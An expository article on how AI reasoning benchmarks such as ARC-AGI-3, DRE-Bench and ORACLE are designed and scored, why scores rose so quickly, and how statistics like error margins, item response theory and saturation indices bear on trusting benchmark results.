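A developer can train a model for a private test set without seeing its tasks. The model can invent new tasks of the same kind, solve them, check the solutions with a program and train on its successful reasoning. After millions of such tasks, few rules in a private set will be entirely unlike anything in training. The format of ARC-AGI tasks also makes this easier. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that they share a very specific structure, in which the solver looks for the simplest rule and each task has exactly one right answer.

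*Truly Assessing Fluid Intelligence of Large Language Models through Dynamic Reasoning Evaluation* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents DRE-Bench, which uses similar grids but generates many versions of each rule. Annotators wrote two programs for each of its 36 tasks, one to produce input grids and one to compute the right output. If the rule is that a shape moves right, for example, the distance can range from 1 to 30 cells. The tasks fall into four levels, from simple attributes such as size, through spatial changes and multi-step planning, to physical ideas such as gravity.

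Yang and colleagues report that scores fall as the level rises, and that every model failed at the tasks on physical concepts. But the levels are only a rough guide to difficulty. Claude 3.7 averaged 58.8% on the first level and 58.4% on the second. Its scores also varied within levels. It scored 65.2% on size and 13.3% on shape in the first level, and 54.4% on planning and 2.5% on sorting in the third.

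They also argue that a model whose score drops on more complex versions may never have understood the rule. The drop may instead come from occasional slips, since one wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. A model that gets each cell right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, will still fail about a third of grids with 400 cells.

### Choosing the experiments

*Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026; first posted in August 2025) had models collect their own examples, which grid puzzles supply ready-made. A program follows a hidden rule, such as a cipher or an electronic circuit. The model submits inputs of its choice, sees the outputs, and after 10 or 20 turns has to predict the outputs for inputs it did not try.

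The ORACLE benchmark has 96 hidden rules of six types. OpenAI's o3 did best of 19 models, scoring over 70% on most types of easy rules and about 40% on most types of hard rules. Thirteen other models had failed a short qualifying test.

Many of the models chose poor experiments. On one circuit with eight inputs, o4-mini scored 0% and almost always switched on a single input at a time. Such trials cannot distinguish a circuit that responds when either or both of two inputs are on from one that responds only when exactly one of them is on.

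Yin and colleagues then withheld all the outputs until the model had chosen every input. Three models did about as well as when they saw each output immediately, so they seem to have made little use of earlier outputs when choosing later inputs. Ten turns may also have been too few for a better plan to improve the results.

Most of the hidden rules in ORACLE are not new. The easy ones include the Fibonacci sequence, a standard sorting method and the path of a thrown object. A model that recognises one of these after two or three trials can recall the rest of the rule, so a high score would be weaker evidence of discovery than it appears.

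### The design of ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, tries to test models on rules they have not met. It consists of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player can use at most five keys, an undo button and clicks on cells, and nobody explains the controls or the goal. Nothing happens until the player acts, so quick reactions don't matter. The first level of each game is easy, and in later levels the player has to combine what they have learned.

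The designers ruled out letters, numbers and familiar symbols such as keys, and tried to avoid any resemblance to existing games. To check that two of their own games were different enough, they asked whether a single program less than half as long as the two separate solutions combined could solve both. They also rejected levels that random moves could win too often.

| Set | Games | Use |
|---|---|---|
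| Public | 25 | Demonstration |
| Semi-private | 55 | Testing commercial models through their developers' servers |
| Fully private | 55 | The annual competition |

The private games are harder and use mostly different mechanics. This is meant to keep practice on the public games from also being practice for the private ones, as it was in the earlier tests. As with any private test of a commercial model, the semi-private games reach the developer's servers.

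Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and a game was accepted only if at least two of them completed every level. *ARC-AGI-3* therefore states that humans can solve 100% of the games, though a typical person may not solve them all. A game that only one person in ten can complete would still pass this check about 26% of the time, but many of the games had six or more successful players.

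The score depends on how many actions the model needs. For each level, the designers ranked the people who completed it by their number of actions and took the middle one (the slower of the two middle ones if the number was even) as the baseline:

level score = (baseline actions / model's actions)²

A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. In practice, the test stops a model at five times the human number. Later levels count for more, with a weight of 1 for the first, 2 for the second and so on. Here is an invented game with five levels:

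| Level | Weight | Baseline | Model | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | Not completed | 0% |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | Not reached | 0% |

The game's score is (1 × 100% + 2 × 25% + 3 × 25%) / 15, or 15%, even though the model completed three of the five levels. (Beating the baseline earns a small bonus, but a game's score can never exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which is 40% here.)

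The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. With this formula, a model that completed only the first level of every five-level game, at the limit of five times the baseline, would score 0.27%. A score under 1% therefore indicates very poor play but does not prove that a model could do nothing.

### From 0.5% to 79% in eight months

The scores rose very quickly. The table gives the best results for six models on the semi-private games.

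| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the July score for Opus 5. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the foundation's two scores for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, and his earlier post *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives the 79%. The foundation's results table lists 97.7% for Fable 5.2 without naming the setup. That score presumably comes from the adapted setup, since it is so far above 79%.

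In the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup, every model plays using the same simple program and keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that GPT-5.6 Sol therefore lost its reasoning after each action. OpenAI objected in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that people do not use commercial products this way. In its own test, it kept the reasoning between moves and summarised old material when space ran out. ARC Prize at first defended a uniform setup as the fairest comparison, but since September it has reported results from both setups.

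Theched setup can affect a model's score more than the amount of reasoning does. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted setup with reasoning set to "none", 34 points more than its best score in the standard setup. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% because the two models played under different conditions. TNW had also published that comparison.

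The adapted setup seems closer to the conditions for people, who could remember their earlier thoughts. The standard setup gives a better record of progress because its conditions stayed much the same, and the rise in scores under it is still very large. The standard setup is less useful for ranking the top models. If a model's scores on single games have a standard deviation of 35 points, its average over 55 games has a 95% margin of about ±9 points, so Fable 5.2 may not be better than GPT-6.2 Astra.

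### Better generalisation or a familiar kind of game?

The first evidence for better generalisation comes from the private games, whose rules the models had to discover. GPT-6 Astra recorded objects, controls and plans in a compact notation of its own. In the adapted setup, it needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize also attributes Opus 5's lead to better logical reasoning.

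But practice makes players efficient too. The people who set the baseline had never seen an ARC-AGI-3 game before their session and tried about nine in 90 minutes, whereas a model may have played thousands of similar games in training. Developers had time to prepare, because three games were public from July 2025 and 25 from March 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published before the large rise, reports that over a million games had already been played. The Decoder considers targeted training data and reinforcement learning plausible causes of Opus 5's jump.

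Specialised systems show that preparation can greatly raise scores. ARC Prize hired researchers to build software that helps models play three public games, then tested it on games the researchers had not seen. Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on one of these unseen games and stayed at 0% on another. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Tufa Labs won this year's competition with 72.56%, using a system that runs offline, so a score in the seventies evidently doesn't require a leading commercial model. According to ARC Prize, an earlier entry by the same team used a small open model that plays by writing Python.

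The two explanations can both be true. Practice on thousands of invented games might teach a model to explore systematically, which is useful elsewhere, or it might teach only that levels get harder and coloured bars tend to be counters. The results are strong evidence that the best models can now discover unfamiliar rules in small, predictable grid games. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, calls the system impressive but says nobody yet knows how robust the ability is. That seems right, and several experiments could help settle the question.

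The most direct test would use new games that make the same demands as ARC-AGI-3 in another form, such as text adventures with invented physics, and that people find about as hard. If people did equally well on both while a model fell from 80% on ARC-AGI-3 to 30% on the new games, most of its skill would be specific to the grid games. If it stayed near 80%, familiarity with the grid format would be a poor explanation for its ARC-AGI-3 score.

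An easier check would keep the games and change the colour codes, the controls and the shape of the grid. A large drop in score would suggest that the model relies on the format, but a small drop would be less conclusive, since a well-practised model might adapt to such changes easily.

Researchers could also train an open model on many generated look-alikes, as Spiesberger and colleagues did with reworded test items, and see whether it improves only on ARC-AGI-3 or also on ORACLE. Running the early-2026 models in the adapted setup would show how much of the rise came from the setup.

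The next version of ARC-AGI will offer another check, if ARC Prize tests existing models on it before developers can train on its format. In a comparable check in July, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.8% on the newer ARC-AGI-3. Part of that difference came from the standard setup, which discarded the model's reasoning between moves. A fair test of the next version would therefore have to let every model keep its reasoning between moves from the first day of testing.

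## How far the scores can be trusted

Many newer tests are about as small as ARC-AGI-3, because people have to write or check each item, or wait for it to appear. With so few items, either of two similar models can score higher by chance.

### Margins of error

Suppose a model gets a share p of n items right, and the items are a random sample of all those the test's makers could have used. The standard error of its accuracy is:

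SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For the difference between two independent results, the standard errors combine:

SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error. If two models each score about 80% on 100 items, the standard error is 4 points for each score and 5.7 points for the difference between them, so the scores have to differ by about 11 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

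| Items in each test | Smallest difference that counts at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 30 | 20 points |
| 100 | 11 points |
| 500 | 5 points |
| 1,000 | 3.5 points |
| 3,000 | 2 points |

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the formula usually makes the margin far too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. In the extreme case, where a model solves all 30 AIME problems, the formula gives a standard error of zero, although a model with a true success rate of 90% would also solve all 30 about 4% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend other methods, including Bayesian ones, that avoid this problem.

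The formula also assumes that the items are independent. DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage will probably get several of its questions wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats each passage as a cluster, which raises the standard error for DROP from 0.44 to 1.34 points. For MGSM, which has the same 250 school problems in ten languages, clustering raises the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62. Variants of one template also form a cluster, which is why the re-evaluation of GSM-Symbolic gave each template its own difficulty.

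If two models answer the same items, a tester can compare them item by item and get a narrower margin. Suppose models A and B take the same 100-item test:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 74 | 10 |
| A wrong | 2 | 14 |

A scores 84% and B 76%. Treated as independent results, these scores have a margin of ±11 points on their difference, so the 8 points could be chance. But the models disagree on only 12 items, and A wins 10 of those. Miller's formula for paired results takes account of r, the correlation between the two models' results:

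SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 · r · SE_A · SE_B)

Here r is 0.65, so the margin shrinks to ±6.6 points and A's lead counts as real.

Language models also give different answers to the same question from one run to the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this variation from that due to the choice of questions. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two models scoring near 50% must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant if their results are treated as independent. Comparing the models question by question and averaging over many runs reduces this to between 2 and 4 points.

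However, extra runs cannot make up for a lack of questions. Miller gives an example in which a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. If the model answers each question twice instead of once, the variance of the score falls by a third. With four answers it falls by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds.

Pairing results by question helps little in measuring contamination with a matched copy of a test. The score gap compares one model's results on two different sets of questions, so the larger margin of error applies. A test such as GSM1k therefore needs far more items to measure one model's gap than to show which of two models is better at arithmetic. Rewritten items are an exception because each can be paired with its original.

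### Linking tests whose items change

Suppose model A scored 60% on last year's version of a live benchmark, and model B scores 55% on this year's. B may be worse, or the new items may be harder. School examiners solve this problem with anchor items, which appear in both versions. If A got 50% of the anchors right and B gets 62%, B is probably the better model and the rest of the new version is probably harder. With only 50 anchors, this conclusion would still be weak, because the margin of error on the 12-point gap is about ±14 points, even with paired results and a correlation of 0.5.

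Anchors are the oldest items in the test, so a new language model is more likely to have seen them in training than the new items. This would make the model look better, and the new items look harder, than they are. Keeping the anchors private reduces this risk.

A tester can instead run the same old models, called anchor models, on both versions of the test, as LiveBench does. Open models suit this best because nobody can change or withdraw a downloaded copy. Anchor models become useless once the items are so hard that the models fail nearly all of them.

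Item response theory, a method from educational testing, uses all such overlaps at once. It gives each model an ability θ and each item a difficulty b, and estimates both from the record of right and wrong answers:

P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. The item's discrimination, a, sets how steeply that chance rises with ability.

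Suppose, for example, that a is 1 and all the items in a test are equally hard. The zero point is arbitrary, so we can set the old test's difficulty to 0.

| Model | Old test (b = 0) | New test (b = 1) | Ability θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | Not taken | 0 |
| B | 73% | 50% | 1 |
| C | Not taken | 73% | 2 |

B's 73% on the old test gives it an ability of 1. It gets only 50% on the new test, so the new test's difficulty must also be 1. C's 73% on the new test then gives it an ability of 2. Although B and C both scored 73%, C is better, and the formula predicts that it would get 88% on the old test. These estimates depend on B, the only model that took both tests. If B had seen the old items in training, the formula would overestimate the new test's difficulty and C's ability.

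Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply nearly the same formula to whole benchmarks:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. Each model had scores on at least four benchmarks, and these shared models link the benchmarks. The scale is fixed by setting the difficulty to 0 and the slope to 1 for WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

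GPT-4 is rated 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts they would score 23%, 33% and 88%. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year. Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it keeps up to date.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number per model is a simplification, but it works fairly well, with the formula explaining on average 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, which suggests that their developer concentrated on programming. The estimated difficulty of the newest benchmarks is probably too high, because few models had done well on them yet.

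The formula cannot separate capability from contamination. If a model has seen the items of one benchmark, its score there will stand out from its other scores, but training on many of the old benchmarks raises its estimated capability instead. A benchmark whose items change also needs a separate difficulty for each version, or its later scores will make models look weaker than they are.

### How long a test stays useful

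Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks. They compared the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅, and divided the spread by the standard error of the difference:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is 1 if the top five models have the same score, and it approaches 0 as their scores move apart. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated, meaning their index was at least 0.7, and 14 of those were at 0.9 or above.

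That count depends heavily on Akhtar and colleagues' decision to use √n instead of n in the standard error, which treats a test with 500 items as if it had about 22. They chose √n because the benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise almost never count as saturated. With n, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stay in the same saturation band, out of the study's five, although their order changes little. The last column of the table gives R recalculated with n for five of the benchmarks.

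| Benchmark | Items | Spread of the top five | Index (with √n) | R (with n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.6 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 1.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | 8.7 |

For five equally good models with independent errors, R would average about 1.6 and exceed 2.7 only about 5% of the time. LiveBench and MATH-500 therefore look saturated by both the study's measure and the ordinary standard error. LiveCodeBench counts as saturated in the study, but by the ordinary standard error it might still barely separate the top five.

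A high index doesn't always mean that models have mastered the task. The leading models scored about 99% on MATH-500 but only about 79% on LiveBench. Akhtar and colleagues call the LiveBench case stagnation, because the scores of better models might spread out again.

Age and size had the most consistent links to saturation. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend was not significant by itself, but age mattered when all the factors were analysed together. Larger tests had lower saturation indices, partly because the formula includes the number of items.

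The study found no detectable benefit from keeping items private and concluded that secrecy does not prevent saturation, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if secrecy halved the saturation rate, from 48% to 24%, about one of the four would be saturated instead of about two, and that difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

The result for templates is similarly weak, since the 14 templated benchmarks did not differ significantly from the other 46 (p = 0.10). A benchmark counts as templated if its prompts repeat a pattern, such as "What is the capital of…?", even if nobody generates new items. So this comparison does not test whether fresh variants help.

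Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer than others of the same age. One example was ARC-AGI, which models have since nearly saturated. The study also recommends regular updates, but LiveBench, which is regularly updated, had one of the highest indices. Replacing items keeps a benchmark new but doesn't necessarily make it hard enough to separate the best models.

### Construct validity

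A precise, uncontaminated score can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

About 78% of the papers defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and at least 27% took some of their items from convenient sources. Only 16.0% of the papers used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53.4% gave some evidence that their benchmark was valid. The reviewers' judgements were somewhat subjective, and agreement was only moderate on the 46 papers that two people reviewed (0.52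 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

The review makes eight recommendations and applies them to GSM8K, the school arithmetic test:

| Recommendation | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Define the ability | Clear, but does not separate reading from reasoning |
| Measure only that ability | Slips in calculation also cost marks |
| Choose representative items | Varied, but without rewordings to test robustness |
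| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | All the problems were new |
| Prepare for contamination | Needs a marker string and some private items |
| Use statistics to compare models | Large test, with results from several runs |
| Analyse the errors | Not done |
| Justify the test's validity | Needs to explain how school maths relates to reasoning in general |

Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school maths problems, but that calling it a test of logical reasoning needs more care. The same applies to GSM1k and GSM-Symbolic, which inherit its content. Making items new directly addresses only one of Bean and colleagues' eight recommendations, and it can make another harder to meet. AntiLeak-Bench, for example, uses new facts but mostly measures reading.

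A model can also score well because it was trained on the type of task the test uses. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this from training on leaked test items and do not consider it malpractice. But it makes comparisons between models misleading, because some developers prepare their models for a popular test much more thoroughly than others.

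### Rankings and absolute scores

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, one of that paper's authors, thinks benchmarks are better for ranking models than for measuring them. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians would have kept the test sets private, but researchers published them and competed on them for years, and the field still made progress.

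*The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, argues that model rankings carry over to new data but accuracies do not. Every model scored lower on a copy of ImageNet built from new images, but their order hardly changed. Researchers later built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data meant to be as unlike ImageNet as possible apart from its size. When they trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the ranking was the same.

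Some evidence from text also supports this. *SHELF* (2026) compares 24 embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a program can compare them. A synthetic test of sorting books by subject ranked the models in much the same order as two natural collections did. In an earlier comparison with fewer models, the correlations were 0.88 and 0.78. A generated test may therefore be good enough for choosing a model even if its scores are too high or too low.

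Hardt accepts that language models have weakened his case. In the ImageNet era everyone trained on the same data, while today's developers use different and mostly secret data. Many benchmarks also combine dozens of tasks into one ranking, which makes the order less stable. Adding a few weak models can change which top model ranks first, much as a minor candidate can change the result of an election.

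In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) measured how closely 24 benchmarks agree in ranking 61 open models. They used Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.52, so two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of model pairs on average, compared with 50% for random rankings. Even between the two maths benchmarks, τ was only 0.55.

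They then gave every model the same extra training on each benchmark's practice items before testing it. The average τ rose to 0.76, or agreement on about 88% of pairs, and the τ for maths rose to 0.84. They also ranked the models without instruction training by how well they predicted text newly published in 2025. This ranking had an average τ of 0.78 with the benchmark rankings after the extra training. This is better evidence for compression tests than the correlation with MMLU, because every model had the same preparation.

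However, the 61 models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and most tests can be expected to rank a very large model above a very small one. The leading models of late 2026 are probably much closer together. Outsiders also cannot train most commercial models this way, and anyone using a model as released needs to know how it performs without that training.

Many benchmarks have no suitable practice items. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, get round this by training the model on the test questions themselves, with only one solved example. The model first practises on that example, then answers each test question many times, and the training rewards it for agreeing with its own most common answer.

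Wang and Heckel gave this extra practice to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model and to versions of it that other researchers had trained further in reasoning. The published scores of those versions were on average 27 points higher than the original's. After the practice, the difference almost vanished, although a version trained on the outputs of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept its lead. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task.

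But the original model may have learned to reason better from the practice, in which case the published gains were real and the practice reproduced them. Wang and Heckel checked that models improved equally on test questions left out of the practice. This rules out memorised answers, but the models could have improved because they were familiar with the format or because they were better at mathematics. Testing the same models on a different kind of maths problem would help to tell which.

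Rankings also tend to be least reliable for models in the middle, where people need them most. Buyers hardly need a benchmark to tell the safest model from one whose safety training has been removed, but they do need one to compare the models in between. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranked models by how safe their responses were, using several combinations of test and scoring method. Gemma-2-IT always stayed within the same three places at the safe end. Models in the middle moved the most, especially those adapted for finance or medicine, and one finance model moved across nine places.

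Rankings are not enough for some decisions. The best of ten models may still make too many mistakes to give medical advice, and only an absolute error rate on realistic cases would show this. Rankings are the better guide for choosing among models that differ widely, provided that several tests agree. They cannot show how much of a model's ability carries over to new items, since all the models could lose 20 points and keep the same ranking.

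### Predicting performance in real work

Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A time horizon is the length of task, by the time people need for it, that a model completes at a given success rate. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models and tried it on the rest. It explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon:

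time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 · C − 4.58)

For GPT-4, with a capability of 1.60, this gives about 4 minutes, and for GPT-5, with 2.65, about three hours.

Single benchmarks mostly predicted less well. Eighteen of the 38 had enough models in common with METR's data, and the median one explained 62% of the variation. SWE-bench Verified and LiveBench did worse than guessing the average for every model. Contamination might explain the result for SWE-bench Verified, but LiveBench was designed to limit contamination. Newer items were evidently not enough for good predictions, possibly because LiveBench scores from different dates are not comparable. Both results come from a small number of models, so they are weak evidence against live benchmarks in general.

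Even the 85% is weaker evidence about real work than it seems. METR's tasks are longer and more realistic than exam questions, but they are still test tasks, mostly in software, with clear measures of success. Capabilities and time horizons have also both risen year after year, and any two quantities that do so will be strongly correlated. A stricter check would compare models released within a few months of each other.

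A low score on an unfamiliar test can also understate how well a model could do in real use. Wang and Heckel tried their method on MIMIC-CDM, in which a model diagnoses patients from their history, examinations and laboratory results. Models without instruction training did badly at first, but were about as accurate as doctors after practice on unlabelled cases. The first score would therefore have been useful to a hospital that planned to use a model unchanged, but of little use to one that planned to adapt it to its own records.

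To find out whether new or out-of-distribution tests predict performance in actual use better than old ones, researchers would need each model's scores on both kinds of test and a measure of its performance in use, such as the share of its code changes that a company keeps. They would also need many models. With 20 models, a measured correlation of 0.6 between test scores and performance in use is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.2 to 0.8, so a modest advantage for the new tests would be hard to detect.

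A company choosing between two models can test both on its own past tasks instead of trying to establish how well they generalise overall. If it uses 300 tasks and only one of the models succeeds on 15% of them, the margin of error on the difference between their scores is about ±4 points. Such tasks are usually private, and they resemble the intended work more closely than a public benchmark does.
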